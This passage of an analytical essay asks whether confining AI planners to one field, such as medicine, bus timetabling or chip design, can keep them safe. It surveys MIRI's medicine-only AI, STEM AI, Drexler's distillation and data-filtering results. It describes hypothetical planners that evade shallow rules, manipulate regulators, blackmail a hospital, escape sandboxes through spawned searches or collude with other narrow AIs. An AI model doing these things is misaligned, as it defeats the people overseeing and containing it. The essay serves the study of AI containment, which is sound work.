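# Whether real-world task domains have boundaries that can confine outcome-steering

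## The question and the distinctions it needs

Domain confinement is a family of proposals for making very capable AI systems safe by having them plan within one field of work, such as medicine, software engineering or economics, and leaving the rest of the world to people. A *domain* here is any field of tasks that people treat as a unit, and a *planner* is any system that searches for actions it expects to reach a goal, whatever its internal design. The proposals are a response to *outcome-steering*, which means choosing actions for the effects one predicts they will have on the world. Doctors and bus managers do this every day. It becomes a problem when a planner far better at it than any person can consider actions anywhere in the world, because the surest way to reach its goal may then involve interfering with somebody's bank account or with the people who could switch it off. The hope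 is that a planner confined to oncology would look for ways to reach its goal only within oncology.

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, sets out Microsoft's plan for "domain specific" superintelligences in areas like medicine, and argues that they pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a system without limits. This restraint may make the systems less capable, since Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), however, argues that a protein-folding system performs better because it concentrates on proteins, even if its builders need to know less and less about proteins themselves.

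*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, describes two thresholds. A system above the lower one can deliver much of what people want from superintelligence, and a system above the higher one could cause a catastrophe. A system between the two would be worth having, but Mateusz leaves open whether such a gap exists.

Keeping a planner ignorant of people in particular can also make its plans easier to evaluate. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its owners first run it on made-up city data and inspect the designs. Any such AI has a *world model*, which it uses to predict the results of events and actions. If that includes a good *human model*, which predicts what people believe, want or will do, a design may impress the inspectors because the AI has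 worked out what would impress them. If the AI has no human model, the inspectors' approval is better evidence that the design is good.

A goal's *causal footprint* is everything that affects whether the goal is reached, together with everything that pursuing it affects. Outcome-steering can be confined to a domain only if the footprint fits inside that domain, or nearly so. Factors outside the domain must have little effect on success, and the planner's actions must have little effect outside the domain. The name of a field is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Suleyman's hopes for clean energy, for example, involve the grid, water systems, manufacturing processes and supply chains, which already make up a good part of the economy.

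### A bus timetable and a full bus

Suppose a bus company has 12 buses and a list of 200 daily trips, each with a starting point, an end point and a running time. It wants a timetable that gives every trip a bus without putting any bus in two places at once. Anybody can check the result with a pencil. Put each bus's trips in order of departure, and confirm for every consecutive pair that

end of earlier trip + drive to next starting point ≤ start of later trip.

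With all 12 buses in use, 200 trips make 188 such pairs. If all 188 pass, the timetable is right, and the person checking doesn't need to know which town it is for. This is an *output-specified task*, meaning one can judge success from the answer alone. Machines are good at these tasks. Aguirre (2023) goes further in *Close the Gates*, claiming that if people can specify a task precisely, for instance with a calculable measure of success, they can probably train a machine to do it, and generally to do it better than people.

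Now suppose the company asks for 10% more weekday passengers by next spring. This is an *outcome-specified task*, meaning that its success depends on what happens in the world afterwards. It is similar to the tasks that *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) calls "outcome-oriented". Drivers have to accept the new shifts, and passengers have to want to travel where and when the buses go. The council sets the fares and decides whether the bus lane stays. Fuel prices can raise or lower passenger numbers, since expensive petrol pushes motorists onto the bus while expensive diesel may force the company to drop the trips they would have taken.

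The same distinction applies in medicine. Suleyman's evidence of progress towards medical superintelligence is a system that solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where doctors solve about 20% at best. Answers to these puzzles can be marked without measuring whether patients get better.

Still, the two bus tasks are more alike than they look, because someone chose those 200 trips and measured the running times with passengers in mind. If roadworks add fifteen minutes to the hospital run, buses will miss their next departures even though the timetable still meets its specification. An output-specified task is often what remains of an outcome-specified one after people have done the part that requires local knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant see this as a drawback of doing without human models, since either people or systems that do not model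 people must first turn a useful task into a "well-specified, human-independent" one. They find it hard to see how anyone could do that completely for transit, because people will ride it.

### Four boundaries

Someone who says that an AI will "stay in its domain" could mean any of four limits. A *knowledge boundary* limits what the system has learned or can infer. A *scoring boundary* limits which results count towards its success. An *action boundary* limits what it can affect directly. A *causal boundary* is a place in the world itself where influences between a domain and its surroundings are weak or absent. The economist Herbert Simon called a system whose parts are separated in this way "nearly decomposable".

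Engineers can try to impose limits on knowledge, scoring and action, but they have to find a causal boundary rather than impose one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists several ways of imposing limits as work still to be done: filters that keep dangerous material out of training data, methods for making a model reliably "unlearn" what it has picked up, and sandboxes that contain an agent's mistakes.

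With timetabling as the domain, the four come apart quite easily.

| Arrangement at the bus company | Knowledge | Scoring | Action | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduling program sees only the trip list and prints a timetable for the manager | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| The same program sends its timetable straight to dispatch, and the buses follow it | holds | holds | fails | fails |
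| A general chatbot gets the same list and prints a timetable | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| A planner sees only the trip list and prints a timetable, but next spring's passenger numbers decide its score | holds at first | fails | holds | fails |
| A general agent with the office email account draws up the overnight bus-washing rota | fails | holds | fails | holds |

The causal column is marked "fails" wherever buses carry passengers because it describes the town, not the planner. People depend on the 7:40 to get to work no matter who or what drew up the timetable. Washing has a good causal boundary because the order in which buses are washed at two in the morning makes almost no difference to anyone outside the garage, and almost nothing outside affects it. But that boundary offers little protection if the agent in charge of the rota can write to the whole town.

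A system can also do harm through effects it has no information about. The program wired to dispatch has no data on nurses. It may well schedule buses back to back, since slack doesn't raise its score, and then one delay at teatime spreads through the evening and makes nurses late for the night shift. The planner with the passenger target directly controls only what is written on a sheet of paper, but the manager acts on it, so the planner also has influence through the manager. The planner also learns about the town from each score it receives, so its knowledge boundary holds only at first.

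Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical case that separates the boundaries more cleanly. Their subject is an idealised reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose the actions that bring it the most numerical reward. People usually fear that such a system would seize control of the supply of reward. Theirs runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types back replies and rewards. It is designed to maximise only the reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward. By the time its words can reach the outside world, its rewards are already fixed, so changing that world gains it nothing. The scoring boundary holds, and so does the action boundary until the door opens. The knowledge boundary fails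 because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that there is an outside world without ever observing it. They do not consider this a flaw, because they intend their argument to hold even for an agent that knows everything. If they are right, safety need not depend on the agent's ignorance, at least for a system that someone can keep in such a room.

Scoring boundaries are easy to draw badly. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, takes the enchanted broomstick that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Say the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The goal covers one cauldron and one morning, and nothing can score above 1. But a broomstick that maximises its *expected* score can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. Its cameras might be faulty.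 Another bucket raises the probability by a hair, so there is an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < … < 1,

where U is the score. The workshop floods. A timetabling planner built the same way would check its 188 pairs again and again, then ask for a second computer to check the first. Arbital's repair is to let the broomstick accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 and then stop. Even that does not rule out flooding the workshop, since a flood also fills the cauldron.

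### Three claims that sound alike

Critics of confinement say that a planner cannot do useful work in a real field without modelling what lies outside that field. This claim could mean at least three things, and people often shift between them when arguing about it.

The *whole-world claim* is that a planner must model the entire world. This is plainly false for the clash-free timetable, but it holds for some idealised agents, including the one in the sealed room. Cohen and colleagues prove that this agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whatever the task, but the proof assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. The agent therefore "has to simulate the entire world, alongside many other world-models", and no real computer could run it. It must model this much because its guarantee covers every task, and no bus company needs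 such a guarantee.

The *dependence claim* is that a planner must model whatever its success depends on. This is much harder to dismiss, since a planner whose model leaves out the council will make bad predictions when the council raises fares. It is less clear how much the planner must model. That depends partly on the *horizon*, which is how far into the future the results that count extend. Fuel prices barely affect next week's passenger count but may be the main influence on the count in five years. A crude approximation may also be enough, such as a single figure for the share of passengers lost with each fare rise. People can also supply part of the model. If the manager deals with the council and the drivers' union, the software may not need to model either. Mateusz separates the abilities of an AI model from those of the "joint system" around it, and holds that the joint system determines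 the effects. The dependence claim might then be true of the bus company but not of its software.

The *danger claim* is that a planner must model enough of the outside world to become dangerous. This claim matters most for safety, and it does not follow from the dependence claim alone. Knowing that the hospital's day shift ends at seven helps a planner fill buses but not deceive a councillor, whereas knowing which arguments sway the councillor helps with both. Kumar and Garrabrant think the gap is small, writing that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." If so, a planner that has a good human model needs little more to be dangerous. Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to disentangle from those sufficient to do unacceptable damage, and considers such domains common, including medical research. Yet Mateusz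 also suggests in the same post that training for drug research could leave out knowledge of politics and society. It is not obvious that both views can be right, and the answer probably differs by field. Cases such as protein prediction, drug development, software engineering and shopkeeping test all three claims, and a case that refutes the whole-world claim may not refute the danger claim.

### Narrow jobs for general systems

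A task can be bounded even if the system performing it is not. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence, a system able to take on almost any problem, that carries out a series of human orders, each of limited scope. Eric Drexler, in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), likewise described AI systems as performing services with bounded time and resources, but he expected such services to cover, piece by piece, every task that humans do.

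The difference shows when a job goes wrong. Suppose two of the twelve buses break down and the remaining ten cannot cover the 200 trips. The scheduling program reports that no solution exists. A general agent with an email account could instead ask the council for money to hire two buses, or persuade the manager to drop the late trips, which would allow a valid timetable that passes the pencil check. The task is equally narrow in both cases, so the outcome-steering comes from the system.

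In principle, a system with a narrow job can be given only as much power as the job requires, and Arbital lists this as an advantage of the approach, but someone still has to build the limited system. One design on Arbital's list, the "behaviorist genie", would understand the material world well enough to invent new technology but would model human minds minimally or not at all.

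## A proposed AI that knows only medicine

*A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, a September 2025 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI that has learned medicine and nothing else. This AI would know even less than Arbital's behaviorist genie. MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, would prefer that nobody build it.

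The note imagines an international centre that does all the world's frontier AI research, while every country bans such research elsewhere. The centre has orders to stop at the first warning sign, by which MIRI means the sort of behaviour that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus already showed routinely in 2024. MIRI would advise the centre to shut down anyway, but says that if it had to try something, it could use two AIs. A weak one would rewrite the facts and ideas in medical papers in a special-purpose language. The researchers would then train a second AI on this material alone, so that it learned about tumours and enzymes but not about human psychology, the wider world or ways to reprogram itself. MIRI thinks this second AI might possibly find cures for cancer and many age-related disorders before anyone saw a warning sign.

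The rewriting matters because ordinary papers reveal a lot about the people involved. A paper on an ulcer drug may mention that some patients exaggerated how regularly they took their tablets, and it will probably acknowledge a funder. A careful reader can learn from this that people deceive, that others check up on them, and that somebody pays for results.

Even with the rewriting, MIRI does not believe anyone could keep improving such an AI indefinitely. "The facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world," it writes, and an AI that keeps getting better at reasoning about those facts will eventually start to reason about that world. Some medical problems also reward general intelligence, so an AI that keeps improving at medicine becomes smarter in general.

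The plan therefore depends on getting enough medical work out of the AI before it reaches that point. MIRI treats everything the AI has to know as a "safety burden". It guesses that programming, computer science and AI research would make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine would. It guesses the same about human psychology; predicting individual people, which every large language model learns to do; game theory, which helps with reasoning about conflicts; and decision theory, which helps an AI reason about its own goals.

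MIRI concedes that a narrow version might be possible. It says that with the right people in charge, the project might be "merely extremely dangerous" instead of almost certain to kill everyone. But MIRI would trust at most about ten people with it, and doesn't think governments should take its word for who they are. Its disagreement with Suleyman is therefore mainly about how capable a medical AI could become while remaining confined, rather than whether one could exist, and "medical superintelligence" is a very ambitious goal.

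### Five premises

MIRI's metaphor of shadows is short, but Barnett and Gillen, who worked at the same institute and were writing for themselves, give most of the reasoning that could stand behind it. They are concerned with AIs that can do science on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. For a medical planner, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can specify a task like curing cancer only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps that lead there.
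2. On the way, the planner will meet obstacles that are new and diverse, and many of them will lie outside medicine.
3. Nobody can prepare a response to every obstacle in advance, so the planner must work out responses as it goes, by predicting which actions will still lead to the outcome.
4. To make those predictions it needs a model of whatever the obstacles involve, including suppliers, regulators and patients.
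5. The abilities that overcome obstacles in medicine also work outside it, including on people who stand in the planner's way.

The first four premises together give the dependence claim, and adding the fifth gives the danger claim. None of them supports the whole-world claim. MIRI comes closest to that claim, but only for an AI that gets *arbitrarily* good at medicine, and people might be happy to stop improving the AI well before then.

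**Only the outcome can specify the task.** Barnett and Gillen's example of success is a treatment that removes every cancer cell from a patient's body and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Nobody can turn that into a recipe. But a research programme consists of many smaller tasks, and for some of these people can say exactly what they want. How much this helps depends on how much of the work the AI is supposed to do. Barnett and Gillen have in mind an AI that replaces researchers or makes research about 30 times faster. If an AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it instantly, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

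1 / (1 − s).

To make research 30 times faster, an AI would have to take over about 97% of the work. An AI that took over 80%, leaving people the fifth that involves suppliers, regulators and patients, would still make research five times faster, a very large gain by ordinary standards. Barnett and Gillen grant in a footnote that an AI can be both safe and useful at simpler tasks, such as writing fairly simple code. They doubt that such an AI could speed up research dramatically, since it couldn't design novel experiments or come up with new theories. Whether an AI could take over 80% of the work without those skills is an open question.

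**Obstacles will come from outside the field.** In Barnett and Gillen's examples, the designer of a fusion rocket has to deal with a steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or find another supplier if it is bad. A coding assistant runs into strange hardware glitches, and an AI mathematician may have to invent a new formalism before people can follow its results.

However, people can translate an outside obstacle into terms the planner understands. A rocket company's buyers, for example, can tell the designer that the present steel fails at 900 degrees, and that a better steel costs twice as much and takes six months to arrive. The designer can then decide whether to wait or change the engine without knowing what a supplier is. This works as long as the buyers can tell which numbers matter. If the supplier is secretly skimping on the alloy, the designer sees only unexplained variation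 between batches, and may spend months redesigning an engine to fix a problem that a phone call would have resolved.

**The planner must improvise.** This is hard to dispute, because working out a response to every possible obstacle beforehand would take an enormous amount of computation, and those responses wouldn't work against a new kind of obstacle. A planner that keeps track of the desired outcome can look for a way around an obstacle when it appears.

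Barnett and Gillen also give a definition that helps to show what confinement would have to do. Let *a* be the planner's early actions, *s* the state of the world later on, and *g* whether the planner reached its goal. They call the goal consequentialist if

MI(a ; g | s) ≤ ε,

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another, and ε is a very small number. In words, if you already know how things turned out, knowing what the planner did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. If the tumour is gone and the patient is well, the goal is met, whether the planner got there with a clever molecule or by blackmailing a hospital.

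"Use only medical means" is a different sort of rule. Let *c* be whether the planner kept to it. Now the later state is what tells you almost nothing, provided you know the early actions and the early states:

MI(s ; c | a, early states) ≤ ε.

Barnett and Gillen don't rule out a powerful AI that follows such rules while pursuing an outcome, but they point out that shallow rules are easy to get around. An AI that may not say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. A medical planner that may not contact journalists could, without leaving medicine, write a case report so startling that journalists contact the hospital.

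The planner needs a model of what its obstacles involve, and some knowledge of people belongs to medicine itself. Patients who swallow sugar pills often report less pain. Blood pressure tends to go up when a doctor measures it. People skip doses, especially of drugs they have to take four times a day. MIRI's weak AI would have to decide whether these are facts about medicine or about psychology. Leaving them out would make the second AI misread much of its data, but including them would teach it that patients have expectations, that doctors make them nervous, and that they don't always do as they're told.

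Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, gives a good reason to think that an AI that knows only medicine could infer only a limited amount about the rest of the world. However intelligent a system is, it cannot work out the vocabulary of English from sources unrelated to language, because the words could have been different. Drexler makes the same point about most of the content of academic fields, which depends on how history happened to go, and about chemistry, which depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. A learner cannot get facts like these unless they are supplied, directly or by implication. So an AI that knows only medicine might infer that somebody is measuring the patients, and even that this somebody could switch it off, but it would not infer the name of the hospital's director or the password to the hospital's computers.

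Withholding knowledge from an AI offers some protection, though less than it seems to. It would keep out languages, institutions and names, but not the theory of how to win a conflict, at least if the system is very capable. Drexler lists the fields that even a capable learner given as little knowledge as possible would presumably keep in some form: mathematics, logic, statistics, systems science and computer science. Game theory and decision theory are largely mathematics too. These fields overlap heavily with the ones MIRI considers most dangerous, and MIRI agrees that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could work out programming and machine learning for itself.

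Barnett and Gillen also argue that an AI doing new science must keep learning after its training, because nobody has yet discovered many of the facts and skills it will need. It will have to run experiments, and it may have to read the manual for a machine such as a gene sequencer, which also explains whom to call when the machine breaks. People could choose everything the AI learns from, but Barnett and Gillen expect this to make it much less efficient, so a research group in a hurry would be tempted to let the AI choose for itself.

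### Does skill at medicine bring the rest with it?

The fifth premise is that abilities spread. This is surely true when two tasks are nearly the same. A program that finds the fastest route for an ambulance can also find one for a getaway car, and training it only on ambulances won't prevent that. It is harder to say whether finding drugs and manipulating regulators are as alike as those two tasks.

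People who doubt that a medical AI would also become good at taking control point to how humans came by their abilities. Our ancestors had to find food, survive their rivals and win status, all in bodies that could die, so it's not surprising that clever people often want power. Genes also pass on very little knowledge, so every child has to learn almost everything, which favours very general learners. A network that learns from research problems is under neither pressure. It might become far better than any human at understanding cells long before it became any good at taking control, because its training never rewarded that. It might also lose track of long projects if it had never needed to remember a plan for more than a few hours.

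The usual answer is that research also involves pursuing goals. A mathematician proves a lemma to prove a theorem. A biologist looking for an experiment to distinguish two hypotheses is already choosing actions for their results. On this view, people overestimate how far they can advance an AI's scientific ability without also getting outcome-steering, because they don't know what the two have in common.

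Neither side has a decisive experiment, but it would help to ask what training rewards. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* recalls an earlier estimate of a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training systems on the outcomes of tasks that involve influencing the world over long horizons. The same estimate put the chance that scaling up pre-trained models would by itself lead to misalignment at 5–10%. On this account, the most important factor is whether the training tasks run long enough for gathering resources and seeking power to improve the outcome.

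If that is right, the time horizon of a medical AI's task matters more than the fact that the task is medical. An AI scored on predicting which molecule will bind to a protein finishes in seconds, and money would be no use to it. If it were scored on patients' survival after five years, money, staff and hospital beds would all be useful to it during that time.

Another objection to the fifth premise is that having effects on the world does not make a system dangerous. A program that plays Pac-Man also affects the world, but the best possible way of playing Pac-Man harms nobody, because the program can only move up, down, left or right, the game keeps the score, and nothing outside the maze could help it. To say the same about a medical AI, you would have to specify what actions it can take. If it chooses molecules from a list and a simulation scores them, the comparison is pretty good. If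 it can ask people to do things, and its score depends on how many patients get better, the comparison fails, since persuading people to do more of what it asks would often raise the score.

### Other ways to keep an AI ignorant

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) examines a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools for looking inside it to make sure that it thinks about nothing else. Hubinger thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably still have goals that put it at odds with humans. The hope is that developers could prevent this in practice, and more easily in a model that doesn't know what humans are like.

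A model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still get out indirectly by creating other models that consider things outside it. Suppose a chemistry AI writes a search program to explore reactions faster than it can itself. Nobody has checked what that program takes into account, which may well include the computer it runs on. According to Hubinger, developers could try to prevent the model from running such searches, or make sure that every search is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the immediate result.

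Hubinger also objects that a STEM AI might produce powerful technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build without making it easier to control. Its work on protein folding and nanotechnology might bring larger benefits than any other use of advanced AI, but it could not help make other AIs safe, because that requires thinking about people. MIRI's note avoids this problem by assuming that a worldwide ban is already in force.

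Drexler approached the matter from the other end. Where MIRI would clean up the reading material, he would start by emptying the reader. His 2015 report assumes that an AI capable of improving AIs already exists and that nobody can understand its contents. The developers ask it to rewrite itself as the smallest program that can still learn just as well:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest description) → distilled AI.

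Vocabulary, history and plans for acting in the outside world take up space, and a learner doesn't need them to learn, so a program under pressure to be small should drop them. The developers then teach copies of the empty learner one speciality each and record everything they put in. Drexler also proposes ways to limit what a specialist learns from its tasks. The developers can restore it to a saved state after every job, so that it forgets what the job revealed. They can also shrink it again after training, into a program that can no longer learn.

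Drexler's design has the most precautions of all these designs, but he acknowledges where they fall short. In some areas people can set clear limits on what a specialist could infer about other fields, but in others, he writes, such inference "may be broad and unpredictable". Narrow specialists are also not much use by themselves, so people will combine them and add another specialist to talk to the users. The combined system can be risky even if each part is safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, raises a similar worry that narrow AIs could collude.

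Bengio and colleagues would limit both what a narrow agent knows and what it can do. Developers would train it on a limited dataset, or extract it from a general model, and then restrict its actions to its speciality, such as driving a car or operating a robot that makes drug candidates. They think this might make the risk small enough, though it wouldn't remove it entirely. Their preferred design, Scientist AI, may instead learn about the whole world, people included, but it has no goals and only estimates how probable various answers are. They suggest using it to check whether a narrow agent's next action could cause harm.

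*AI and World Models* (2026) describes a more recent proposal for a narrow AI, an "Engineer AI" that can only create engineering devices, such as computer programs, each with a theory that people can use to show that the device is safe. But whether a device is safe depends on the world it will operate in, so Engineer AI needs a world model. It also has to discuss with its user what the device is for. That requires some common ground with the user, which seems to require at least a rudimentary model of humans.

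That difficulty affects every design on this list. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, admit that even a task that seems unrelated to people reveals something about why people wanted it done. A collection of puzzles, for example, contains information about whoever designed them. An AI trained in a virtual world would, they suggest, be much less likely to acquire human models than one trained on text and video that people made, but it would presumably also know nothing about cancer.

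The inspectors can leak information too. Suppose the owners in the transit example reject a design that looks wrong, adjust the AI and test it again, and repeat this thirty times. The inspectors may accept the final version because its designs are good or because their flaws are hard to see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure towards hidden flaws is weaker than the pressure from an AI that models its inspectors, but it exists even if the AI knows nothing about inspectors. MIRI makes the same complaint about AI companies, which in its view try one patch after another until the visible signs of danger disappear. This is why its imaginary centre has to stop at the first sign of danger and may not look for a fix.

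Critics of this approach reply that it gives up too much usefulness. A useful AI has to pick out what people want from a vast number of things it could do. Each yes-or-no fact about their wishes halves the number of possibilities, so 20 such facts are enough to single out one possibility in about a million. An AI that knows little about people has few such facts. If told to shrink a tumour, it has no reason to avoid a treatment that makes the patient infertile, unless someone remembered to mention infertility. An AI that understands people will be more useful, so somebody will build it unless governments prevent them. The critics may well be right, but their objection counts much more against ignorance as a strategy for competing companies than against MIRI's scenario, where there are no competitors.

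### Designing a faster chip without knowing about people

The drawbacks of an AI's ignorance are easier to judge for a particular job. Suppose somebody wants to get a faster computer processor from an AI that knows physics and mathematics but nothing about people.

| Part of the job | What the AI can do by itself | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the chip should be fast at | Almost nothing | Which programs people run, and how often |
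| Designing the logic | Most of it, from an exact specification | The instructions that existing software relies on |
| Placing and wiring the components | Nearly all of it | The size of the chip and the factory's design rules |
| Planning the manufacturing steps | Predict how light, heat and chemicals behave | What present-day machines and materials can do |
| Building the factory | Structural calculations | Land, permits, suppliers and staff |

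Only the placing and wiring remains mostly intact. That work is valuable, but a general AI with access to the world could do the entire job, including buying the land and applying for the permits. Most of the right-hand column is evidence against the claim that confinement doesn't reduce performance.

Still, some of what people supply is surprisingly small. Take the first row, where the AI can do almost nothing. Suppose that chip A runs a video task in 8 seconds and a database task in 12, while chip B takes 12 seconds for the video and 8 for the database. Neither is faster in itself. If 80% of the tasks that people run are video, the average times are

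A: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.8 seconds

B: 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.2 seconds,

and if 80% are database tasks, the two results change places. Which chip is better depends entirely on people, then, but the AI needs just one number from them, and it doesn't need to know that the number is about people. The dependence claim is true here and the danger claim isn't. The bottom row is different. Nobody can boil a planning dispute down to a single number, and an AI that could handle one by itself would need a good human model.

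Some people would go further and allow only training data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like creatures had built the AI and atoms obeyed different laws. Such an AI would have great difficulty guessing anything about us. It also couldn't plan our manufacturing steps, because its data wouldn't show how light, heat and chemicals behave in our universe. It could only solve a few abstract puzzles about arranging things efficiently.

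Chip design has another drawback that medicine lacks, because an AI that designs processors learns about the kind of machine it runs on. MIRI therefore considers chip design a worse place to start than oncology.

### What happens when developers remove a field

Nobody appears to have built MIRI's medical AI, but there is some mixed evidence about what happens when developers leave a single subject out of a model's training.

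The most encouraging result is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), where Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted relearning the missing material when trained further on as many as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of it. But they could still use dangerous information when it was given to them, for example through a search tool.

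Hacking ability may be harder to remove, though the evidence is one company's account of one model. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

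Drexler's argument suggests one possible explanation for the difference. Much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon consists of facts about particular organisms, which a model can't easily deduce if it hasn't read them. Breaking into a computer takes mostly programming skill and some ingenuity, so a model that learns to program may learn much of how to do it anyway. If so, filters work well against facts but badly against skills that follow from other skills. This explanation fits MIRI's ranking of fields fairly closely, and it would suggest that an AI software engineer that can't hack is hard to build.

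Models can also infer facts that nobody showed them. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various well-known ones. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it. No single training example revealed the answer, so a filter that checks documents one at a time would have passed them all. This kind of inference was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated facts. The model also already knew about Paris, so it only had to recognise the city, which is much easier than inferring that cities exist.

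The developers of these models held back only a small part of what people have written, whereas MIRI would hold back everything except medicine. A medicine-only AI would not know the ordinary programming that hacking builds on, and it would know nothing of Paris and so could not recognise it. It should therefore find the gaps much harder to fill than these models did. It might also be rather bad at medicine, because today's models answer medical questions partly by using what they learned about reasoning from everything else they have read.

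## Blocks world and the frame problem

Around 1970, Terry Winograd, a student at MIT, built an AI whose knowledge was limited to toy blocks, though nobody seems to have built one limited to medicine. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) describes the program, SHRDLU, which accepted typed English commands and questions about a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on it. The table and the robot arm that moved the objects existed only on a screen.

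When told to pick up a big red block, SHRDLU first found a free spot for the green block on top of it. When the user asked why it had done something, it gave the goal of that step, then the goal behind that one, and after a few more such questions it replied that the user had asked it to. Its dictionary did not contain the word "steeple", but after the user defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU built one.

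The program could be this competent because Winograd could list everything that mattered. A database recorded which objects were blocks, what colour they were, where they stood and what they supported. Each action was a short procedure. To grasp a block, the program checked that the arm could handle that sort of object, emptied the hand, and moved it to the top of the block. Nothing else could make a grasp fail, because blocks never slipped and nobody else interfered. When the user claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, SHRDLU answered that there had been only four, which it could safely do because its list of locations was complete.

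Winograd left one property, ownership, for the user to define. The user could tell SHRDLU that they owned every block that wasn't red but nothing that supported a pyramid, and the program worked out that they didn't own the box, because it had a pyramid in it. But ownership only affected SHRDLU's answers to questions about ownership, and no owner could object if the arm moved their pyramid.

All four boundaries therefore held. The program had no information about anything beyond the table, its goals concerned only the table, its arm could reach nothing else, and nothing outside the table could influence the blocks. Winograd could impose even the causal boundary because he made the world as well as the program.

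### Joining small worlds together

Researchers at MIT hoped to make such *microworlds* gradually more realistic and combine them until they approached the real world. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argue in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that this could never have worked, because a set of related facts is not yet a world in the sense that the business world or the theatre world is. Those worlds, they say, consist of purposes, skills and practices as well as objects, and make sense only against a background of concerns that all people share. They call such worlds "local elaborations of a whole that they presuppose" and describe microworlds as "isolated meaningless domains".

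Suppose someone tried to add shopping to the blocks world by putting a price on every block and giving the arm some money. The program could then buy the cheapest blue pyramid. But a real shopkeeper might lower the price because the pyramid is chipped, or because a regular customer's daughter has been looking at it for weeks. Those reasons aren't in the list of blocks or the list of prices, even when the two are combined. Winograd eventually "lost faith" in AI, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, and taught the philosophy of Martin Heidegger in a computer science course.

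The Dreyfus brothers objected to building general intelligence out of small pieces. People who want to confine an AI plan to do the opposite and cut one piece out of the world and keep it separate. The objection still applies to them, since a piece cut out of medicine might resemble a table of blocks more than it resembles medicine. MIRI made much the same complaint when it described medical facts as shadows of a larger world. However, the Dreyfus brothers allow an exception for theoretical physics. Doing physics takes skills that perhaps nobody can write down, but the laws of physics don't refer to those skills, so a machine could work out the consequences of the laws without ever having been a physicist. Their argument is therefore much stronger for shopkeeping than for physics, and it doesn't show that every field is inseparable from the rest.

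### Two hundred things that don't happen

Listing what matters proved awkward even for very small worlds. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in formal logic that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. They couldn't, because they hadn't included the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book.

This is the *frame problem*: how to describe what an action changes without also having to list everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

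Paint(x, c) ⟹ x now has colour c

Move(x, p) ⟹ x is now at place p

Suppose box A is red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. By common sense, we would conclude that there is now a blue box in the garden. But from the rules for painting and moving, we can prove only that there is a box in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a thing changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add *frame axioms*, such as "moving a thing does not change its colour" and "painting a thing does not move it".

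The number of frame axioms grows roughly with the number of actions times the number of facts. With 10 actions and 20 facts, there are 200 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 20 of those pairs are real effects, and the other 180 each need a frame axiom stating that the action leaves the fact unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there are 100,000 pairs, and in nearly all of them the action doesn't affect the fact.

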